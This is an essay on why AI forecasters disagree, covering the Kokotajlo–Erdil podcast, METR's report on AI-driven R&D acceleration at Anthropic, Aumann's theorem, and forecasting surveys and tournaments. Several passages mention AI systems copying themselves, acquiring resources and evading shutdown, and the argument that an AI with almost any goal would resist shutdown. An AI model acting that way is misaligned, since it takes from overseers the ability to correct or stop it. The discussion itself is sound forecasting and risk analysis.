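In late November 2026, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave nearly the same probabilities as Ruth and Paul. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil works at Google DeepMind and previously helped run Epoch AI. They discussed whether, before 2029, there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon become more competent than any human expert. Their host, Dwarkesh Patel, put Erdil at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50% (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected, including that these probabilities are not very far apart.

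### An explosion in software alone

Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differ mainly over the "software-only singularity". This is the idea that better AIs would learn to use a fixed amount of computing power and data more efficiently, which would produce still better AIs, and so on through many orders of magnitude. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence we have doesn't justify high confidence that this will happen.

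Early evidence might fit very different timelines. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of AI software quality doubles the speed of research but also uses up the easier ideas, so the next doubling requires more research. The first doubling takes six months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 4.5 months and the first ten take just under two years. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 7.5 months and the first ten take almost 17 years. Someone who has seen only the first doubling can't tell which of the two cases they are in.

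Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly. Two steps that are each just over 50% likely have a joint probability of only a little over 25%, so he has to be more confident than that for the joint probability to exceed 50%. For example, an 80% chance that full automation comes early enough and a 70% chance that an explosion then follows in time would give 56%.

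Kokotajlo and Erdil may have been assessing slightly different claims. Erdil's figure was 10–20% for the three years to November 2029, or 7–14% before 2029 if the risk is the same every month. Kokotajlo's prediction that humans will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years assumes that nobody substantially slows the AI companies down, but Erdil gave his figure without that condition. If Kokotajlo's probability is 60% without a slowdown, and he thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent the explosion, his overall probability is 45%.

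Their disagreement also looks much larger when they give dates. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median may once have been even later, since Patel titled the opening of an earlier interview with him "AGI will take another 3 decades".

### What a bet would show

The odds at 20% and 50% differ by a factor of four, as they did for Ruth and Paul. Kokotajlo's probability is above 50%, so the actual factor is somewhat larger. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a Bayes factor of 2, would take someone from Erdil's 20% to 50%, which is a good reason to call the gap modest. The odds at the two ends of Erdil's own range of 10–20% already differ by a factor of 2.25.

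If the two probabilities came from models, we could compare the models' assumptions and find the one responsible for the gap. But a forecaster has to decide how far to trust a model before its output becomes a credence. If the probabilities are odds at which Kokotajlo and Erdil would bet, they also reflect doubts about the models, hunches, and what each thinks of the other's judgement. Uniqueness is a claim about these betting odds, because it concerns a person's response to their total evidence. They are harder to check than model outputs, since even the forecaster may not be able to list everything that went into them.

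A loan would reveal Kokotajlo's credence better than an ordinary bet. He expects an intelligence explosion to end badly unless companies slow down, so a ticket that pays $100 if one happens is worth little to him. Suppose instead that Erdil gives Kokotajlo $100 now, and Kokotajlo repays $160 at the start of 2029 if there has been no explosion. Ignoring interest, Erdil, at 20%, expects to get back 0.8 × $160, or $128, while Kokotajlo, at 50%, expects to repay $80. Any repayment between $125 and $200 would suit them both. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet of this form in 2017, with Caplan paying in advance. If Kokotajlo or Erdil refused such terms, we would have some reason to doubt that his stated number was his credence, though he might just dislike betting.

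### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Three weeks before the podcast, METR published new evidence about the first stage of such an explosion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses whether Anthropic is improving its Claude models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

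METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes this as about two years of progress in one. This result includes several models that Anthropic hasn't released. Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

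The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This could mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest model made them as much as 12 times faster. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR also warns that its index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks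 that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He says publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might help other developers go faster.

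For outsiders, the report is mainly testimony, so its strength as evidence depends on how far they trust METR. An article in Mother Jones gives some reasons for caution. METR depends on companies for access, and one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. Suppose two readers agree that if progress had doubled, there was a 90% chance that METR would report it. If progress hadn't doubled, the first reader thinks there was a 10% chance that METR would still report a doubling, and the second thinks 45%. The report then has a Bayes factor of 9 for the first reader and 2 for the second. If they started with the same odds that progress had doubled, their odds now differ by a factor of 4.5.

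Readers might still have disagreed if they had seen the removed evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within METR's team. These researchers had much more evidence in common than two podcast guests could, although their backgrounds still differed.

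### Kokotajlo, Lifland and the other readers

The report had a large effect on Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* when an automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. By November they were mainly forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher" instead. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

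| | Median for automated coder, April 2026 | Median for superhuman AI researcher, before METR's report | The same, after METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | End of 2028 | 2027 |
| Lifland | Mid-2030 | About 2030 | 2027 |

The first column isn't directly comparable with the others, which use a more demanding milestone. But both forecasters now expect that milestone sooner than they expected the easier one in April. The gap between their forecasts has shrunk from two years to at most one. All the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

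Kokotajlo and Lifland's timelines differed in April even though they share a great deal of evidence and build their models together. Kokotajlo estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 months, and Lifland estimated every 4.5 months. A model like Claude Opus 4.6 would need roughly eleven doublings to reach an 80% horizon of one working year, so the half-month difference adds up to less than six months. The rest of the gap must come from other judgements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, name two that are hard to make: how long a horizon an automated coder needs and whether the doublings will speed up.

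In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate of 1.9 gives roughly this number. Even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast from August, the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%.

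They then tried several ways of forecasting when the superhuman researcher would arrive. One was to apply Bayes' rule by keeping only the runs of their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The median of those runs was February 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and most of the other methods gave dates in the second half of 2027. So "2027" is a judgement about which methods to trust, and no single model produced it. The November speedup should also reduce their trust in the model. If a rival model had given that speedup a 20% chance, the evidence would favour the rival by at least 5 to 1.

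Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If this range covers their individual forecasts, as seems likely, the highest and lowest odds differ by a factor of about 3.4. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil, even though Lifland and colleagues write their forecasts together.

Others moved less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi; RSI is recursive self-improvement) that he made only minor changes because he had expected something like this. He was surprised that others hadn't, and mentions that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a later post on thezvi, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Patel (2026), in *Paul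 Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if development doesn't slow down.

Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". It also describes later research by OpenAI that found only a small increase in the company's own rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam, who uses data from OpenAI and Google to criticise METR's time horizons, complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

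The size of someone's update doesn't show whether it was rational. Someone who was already nearly certain that progress had doubled should barely update when METR confirms it, while someone who had thought it very unlikely should update a lot. Mowshowitz makes the more serious charge that anyone surprised by METR had misjudged the evidence, because AI companies had been describing this acceleration publicly for months. A defender of uniqueness can make this charge once she knows what the earlier evidence supported, but a permissivist also has to show that the earlier forecasts were outside the permissible range.

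### What each of them might have known

Kokotajlo and Erdil could both read METR's published text. Neither is likely to have seen what Anthropic removed, but each may have other private evidence. Erdil works for a company that builds leading AI models and may know about results there that Kokotajlo doesn't. Kokotajlo did policy research at OpenAI, as he told Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, but he left in April 2024, so most of what he saw there is now old. People can properly let confidential information affect the number they give, but they can't mention it among their reasons.

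Such access can make a difference. Anthropic published a risk report in August and gave METR a fuller private version. METR compared the two and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. An outsider who read the public report carefully would have had reasonable but misleading evidence.

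Background experience is harder to separate from a person's epistemic standards. Erdil went from Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends, to Mechanize, a company set up to automate all work. He may have learned there how many obstacles remain to automating a job even when a model is capable. If so, his caution about extrapolating is partly a response to evidence. But if he was equally cautious before he worked on any of this, his caution may be part of his standards, and he may not know which explanation is right.

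Some evidence can't be put into words. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because of how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who has used a model for weeks can have good grounds for being impressed that they can't convey to anyone who hasn't. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen suggested in the 1990s that something like this might explain his disagreement with David Lewis about free will. They had discussed all the arguments, and he respected Lewis enormously, but perhaps he had some insight that he couldn't communicate. But Lewis could have said the same, and when both sides claim such an insight, each has evidence that the other may have one too.

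These differences could easily account for a factor of four in the odds, so the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil is not a clear counterexample to uniqueness. But Erdil didn't say that he had private data. He spoke of "the evidence we have", as though they shared it and disagreed about what it supports.

### Aumann's theorem

Unshared evidence can excuse a disagreement only up to a point. In "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people share a prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two people have different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

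Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities, numbered 1 to 4, and the AI milestone arrives by 2035 in possibilities 1 and 4 but not in 2 or 3. Ruth learns from a private report whether the true number is in the first pair (1 or 2) or the second (3 or 4). Paul learns from his own private report only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of report the other has. The true number is 1.

Ruth learns that it is 1 or 2, so her credence in the milestone is 50%. Paul learns that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 33%. They then tell each other their credences.

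1. Ruth says 50%. Paul learns nothing, because she would have said 50% with either report.
2. Paul says 33%. This tells everyone that the number isn't 4, since he would otherwise have said 100%. Ruth already knew that.
3. Ruth says 50% again. If her report had said "3 or 4", she would now know that the number was 3, and she would have said 0%. Paul therefore learns that it is 1 or 2.
4. Paul says 50%.

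They have reached agreement without showing each other their reports, but people can agree without having the same evidence. If Paul's report had instead told him whether the number was odd or even, each of them would have said 50% at once, whatever the number was, and neither would have learned anything. But if they had shown each other the reports, they would have seen that the number was 1 and the milestone was certain.

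The proof is short. If both credences are common knowledge, both people know that the truth lies in some set of possibilities within which Ruth would have the same credence whichever report she had received. The probability of the claim given that set is an average of her credences across those reports, so it equals her credence. The same is true for Paul. With a common prior, the claim has only one probability given that set, so the two credences are equal.

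The last step fails without the common prior. Suppose Ruth thinks possibilities 2 and 3 are each four times as likely as either 1 or 4, while Paul still thinks all four are equally likely, and each knows the other's prior. The conversation goes much as before, except that Ruth says 20% both times. At the end, both know that the number is 1 or 2, but Ruth is at 20% and Paul at 50%, and repeating these figures would teach neither of them anything more.

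Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior. If uniqueness is true, only one hypothetical prior is rational, and all fully rational people have it. Two people who each know that the other is fully rational then know that they share a prior, so the theorem applies. If several priors are rational, two rational people may have different ones, and the theorem doesn't imply that they will agree. It therefore can't be used as an argument against permissivism, because permissivists deny that rational people must share a prior.

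But the theorem does make uniqueness more demanding. If two people first announce credences of 20% and 50%, a defender of uniqueness can explain the disagreement by saying that they know different things. She can't explain it that way if they still disagree once their credences are common knowledge and each knows that the other is rational. One podcast may not be enough to reach that point, since Ruth and Paul still disagreed after the first exchange in the example. But Kokotajlo and Lifland published forecasts together for months, knew each other's numbers, and were still two years apart in April. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them wasn't ideally rational, or at least one doubted that the other was.

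### Are such disagreements honest?

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson took results like Aumann's as a criticism of how nearly everyone argues. In "Are Disagreements Honest?", from the early 2000s, they point out that people knowingly disagree all the time, and that learning of a disagreement rarely changes anyone's mind much. They argue that people who sincerely wanted the truth, and believed the same of each other, wouldn't behave like this. By "dishonest" they mean failing to meet the standards of rationality by which one judges others, which doesn't require lying. People usually fail because they deceive themselves about how reliable they are. On this view, Kokotajlo and Erdil should each treat the other's number as evidence about as good as their own, and end up with roughly the same one.

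Permissivists will object to the common prior. Hanson replies that differences in priors come from causes such as genes and upbringing. He thinks I shouldn't keep a prior that differs from yours unless I have some reason to think that mine had better causes. This is very close to White's argument about arbitrary beliefs, and a permissivist can reply, as Schoenfield does about standards, that nobody can assess priors without starting from one. Someone who found that answer too convenient in the pill case will probably find it too convenient here.

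Common knowledge of anyone's credence is also unrealistic, since nobody can verify an endless series of claims about who knows what. But Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that a similar result holds if high confidence replaces knowledge. Suppose two people with a common prior are each at least 95% confident of what both credences are, at least 95% confident that both of them are that confident, and so on. Their credences can then differ by at most 10 percentage points, which would rule out a gap of 30 points. Reaching agreement needn't take forever either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that the number of messages two people need to come close to agreement depends on how close they want to be, and doesn't grow with the amount of evidence they have.

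The most practical objection is that real people make mistakes and know that others do. Kokotajlo can accept a common prior and still keep his number if he thinks Erdil has reasoned badly about the software-only singularity, and Erdil can think the same of him. Cowen and Hanson reply that the two would then just be disagreeing about which of them makes more mistakes, and most people flatter themselves about that. The warning is fair, but one of them may be the better forecaster and have good evidence of it. Neither has much evidence of that here. In August, Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR seems to have found in November, and he erred by being too cautious, while Erdil's 20% can't be scored before 2029.

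## The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration: what long argument left unresolved

Kokotajlo and Erdil had one podcast to explain their disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, paid 22 people to argue about AI for eight weeks. Half doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe this century, and the other half worried that it would. By the end, each side could explain the other's case, but they still disagreed widely.

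The participants argued mainly about risk, not about when AI will reach any milestone, so the project doesn't directly test whether two AI timelines can both be rational. But many of their arguments were about how quickly AI will develop, and the project shows what can happen when well-informed people have plenty of time to share their arguments.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

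In 2022, the Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on short-range questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly taken in the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) designed a more intensive project partly to test this suspicion, and describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

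The institute chose eleven sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the other side, it wanted people likely to give a probability above 10%, and first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, for names. The eleven it found were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI.

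The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks they had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this might be the most important century in history, and most of them questioned experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

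Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
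| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| The world economy grows by over 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' median odds of a catastrophe differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and 210 at the end. For Ruth and Paul, the factor is four. Moving from the sceptics' final median to the worried group's would take almost eight independent pieces of evidence, each with a Bayes factor of 2.

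The two groups' forecasts converged only slightly, and little of that was due to the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their probabilities and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Apart from one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

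### Could they state each other's case?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations of the disagreement, including that the two sides hadn't understood each other. To test this one, the researchers asked everyone after the project for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers.

The sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and that people will probably learn to control AI. The worried participants gave nearly the same list when they summarised the sceptics' case. The sceptics summarised the worried participants' case about as accurately, citing the speed of progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. They also attributed to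 the worried group an argument that its members rarely made, that we should prepare for extremely dangerous scenarios even if they are unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, which seems about right. A law student can summarise both sides of a case without knowing which is stronger, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But readers who thought the superforecasters just needed more exposure to the arguments had expected their forecasts to move more than they did.

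### Events due before 2030

Another possible explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen soon. Suppose Alice gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%, but both think it is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They will almost agree in 2030, whichever happens. Rosenberg and colleagues use "crux" to mean a question whose answer would change people's minds in this way. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising and more careful forecasts on four.

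None of the cruxes explained much of the gap. The one that explained the most was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2%, and a worried participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael 31.5%. Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% if they did and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake's would stay at about 0.2% either way. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer will remove about 5% of this pair's disagreement on average.

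Even that 5% depends on whose forecast one uses. A coherent person can't expect new evidence to move her credence in one particular direction. Yael's two possible future credences, weighted by Yael's own probabilities, average 22.9%, so Yael expects the gap of 22.7 percentage points to stay the same on average. Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely, and so should expect the gap to shrink to about 20.9 points, almost entirely because Yael's credence will fall. Rosenberg and colleagues used a probability between Blake's and Yael's.

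Arithmetic also partly explains the sceptics' lack of movement. Someone with a credence of 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later be 1% or higher, so it would be unfair to call her stubborn just because she doesn't expect to change her mind.

The participants also disagreed about what various events would show. Ten of the 22 thought that economic growth above 15% a year would make a catastrophe more likely, because it would mean that AI had become very powerful. Eight thought it would make a catastrophe less likely, because people would evidently have kept such powerful AI under control, and four thought it made no difference. So besides having different priors, the participants disagree about whether the Bayes factor is above or below 1.

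For each side, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people whose judgement that side already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five well-known AI alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. One sceptic said of these researchers that "they seem to think very differently to me". Under Schoenfield's principle that we should defer only to people who share our standards, this is a defensible reason not to update, but it also makes it easy for a group to keep sharing the same mistake.

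### The same century, four hundred years apart

Rosenberg and colleagues found much more support for the third explanation, that the two sides had different expectations about the long term. The groups agreed that AI will probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Assuming a catastrophe requires AI this capable, the sceptics' medians imply about a 0.13% chance that such AI, if it arrives, would lead to one before 2100, and the worried group's medians imply about 23%. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from what the two sides think would happen after such AI arrives.

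The two groups still disagreed about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried group. The worried group put most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The sceptics also expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future 405 years later than the worried group did, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

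The sceptics gave several reasons why AI might do 95% of cognitive work this century without taking over until much later. The last few per cent might include the most important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots may improve more slowly than software. People might also decide not to use such powerful AI widely, which the median sceptic thought 20% likely and the median worried participant 4%.

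Two people can therefore agree closely about when one AI milestone will arrive and disagree by centuries about another that sounds similar. Their agreement about 2100 is also weak evidence that they agree about 2035.

Disagreements about the speed of AI may also be much smaller than disagreements about its dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked experts in AI forecasting and superforecasters how likely AI is to soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters, so their odds differed by a factor of about three, compared with 210 for the disagreement about dangers.

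The last explanation was that the two sides had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when a more intelligent one arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Davidson faced a similar problem in choosing which past technologies to compare AI with, but the comparisons here are even looser. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far such worldviews rest on reasons, and mention motivated reasoning as another possible influence.

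### Were they rational to begin with?

Two people can understand each other perfectly and both be wrong. To use this study against uniqueness, a permissivist has to show that at least one sceptic and one worried participant were both rational at the end, and the study wasn't designed to test that.

The superforecasters had earned their reputation on shorter-term questions. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question was open for 214 days. Nobody has a track record of forecasting events 77 years away, and several participants said that their forecasts were rough guesses. The lowest forecast among the sceptics was one in a billion at the start and one in a million at the end. Unless this was the typing error, someone multiplied their probability by at least a thousand in eight weeks, which suggests that the original figure had little basis.

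Researchers often choose to work on AI safety because they already think the risk is high, so the worried participants' agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks. Because Rosenberg and colleagues picked both groups for their opinions, we also can't infer from the study that informed people in general divide into two camps, one near 0.1% and the other near 20%.

By the end, individual forecasts ran from one in a million to 55%. If all 22 people were rational, the permissible range would be so wide that calling a forecast of AI risk rational would tell us hardly anything about it. Most permissivists would want to say that some of these people had made mistakes, but they would then need a way to identify those mistakes without assuming one side's worldview.

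### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Mistakes are easier to find when people's answers contradict one another. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when it will be possible to build machines that carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which the combined answers imply a 50% chance of each.

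| Survey held in | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts didn't publish the last of these surveys until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it sent 19,874 invitations in December 2024, about 10% of recipients replied, and it analysed 1,580 researchers' answers. The leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled. The median probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. That is between the medians of the Institute's two groups, though it covers a broader outcome.

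An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. As with an automated coder and the automation of remote work, a coherent person can't expect the less demanding milestone to arrive later. They therefore can't accept both of the 2023 dates, which have machines able to do every task years before they can do every occupation.

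*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This would remove the contradiction, but the question is about which machines people could build, not which ones employers will use. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. If so, Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *AI Impacts Survey* whether they really expect AI to be better than us at everything and then sit largely unused for generations. During that time, AIs would also be better and cheaper at AI research. The researchers who ran the survey say they can't fully explain the gap either.

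The results don't show that any individual contradicted himself. AI Impacts put the question about tasks to only some of the 2,778 participants in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the two medians may come largely from different people. However, AI Impacts says that these questions have always received very different answers. It's hard to believe that in every survey one group just happens to expect automation decades later than the other, so the wording probably matters more. Perhaps the word "task" makes people think of tests that AI systems already pass, while "occupation" makes them think of surgeons and judges.

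If AI Impacts had asked Ruth about occupations and Paul about tasks, they might have seemed to disagree by half a century, even though each would have given the other's answer if asked the other's question. In that case, Ruth and Paul would each lack settled credences about automation or hold inconsistent ones.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions and finds a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It recommends giving two such dates instead of a single median year, which is a good way to present the results because it shows the uncertainty. But part of the spread arises because the two questions were worded differently and got answers that can't both be right, so we shouldn't read all of it as the considered uncertainty of AI researchers.

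### How later forecasts scored

Some AI forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. So even if uniqueness is true and every expert adopted the one rational credence, a great deal of uncertainty would remain.

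In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at about four hours.

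The experts' median implies that horizons would double about every seven months, slower than all three trends in METR's January table. Even the slowest trend, which starts in 2019, would have taken the horizon from 1.5 to 3.7 hours by the end of December. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it would be a coincidence if so many people had them that spring. The superforecasters weren't always the most cautious group, though. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037.

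In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares many more forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months. The table gives some of his examples, including two where his own forecast was higher than most but still too low.

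| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
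| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest error was about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

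Most forecasters, however, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, and Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high. His comparison is also informal, because he chose which forecasts to discuss and doesn't give each group a total score under a proper scoring rule.

### What a score can show about rationality

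Paul assigns 2.5 times as much probability as Ruth to the AI milestone arriving by the end of 2035, and Ruth assigns 1.6 times as much as Paul to it not arriving by then. These ratios are small enough that we would learn little from either outcome about whose judgement was better.

A long record is much more informative. Suppose Ruth and Paul also forecast twenty unrelated events, and Ruth gives each one 20% and Paul 50%. If ten of the events happen, that result was about 87 times as likely on Paul's forecasts as on Ruth's. If only four happen, it was about 47 times as likely on Ruth's. Surveys about the coming year are a good way to build such a record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such survey, which the AI Digest has repeated for 2026.

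However, the events have to be independent. If all twenty depend on whether AI keeps improving at its recent pace, they may all happen together, and the factor in Paul's favour is then only 2.5, the same as for a single event. Todd's examples are a little like this. He says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to its earlier rate, and that his forecasts were often halfway between. If the evidence made both possibilities about equally likely, he was right to choose the midpoint, and his forecasts would still have been too slow on one measure after another once the faster trend continued.

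Accuracy also depends on how much evidence a person has. The leaders of AI companies see unreleased models and know how much computing power they are about to buy. They may have forecast better than superforecasters simply because they knew more, and a superforecaster with the same information might have done better still.

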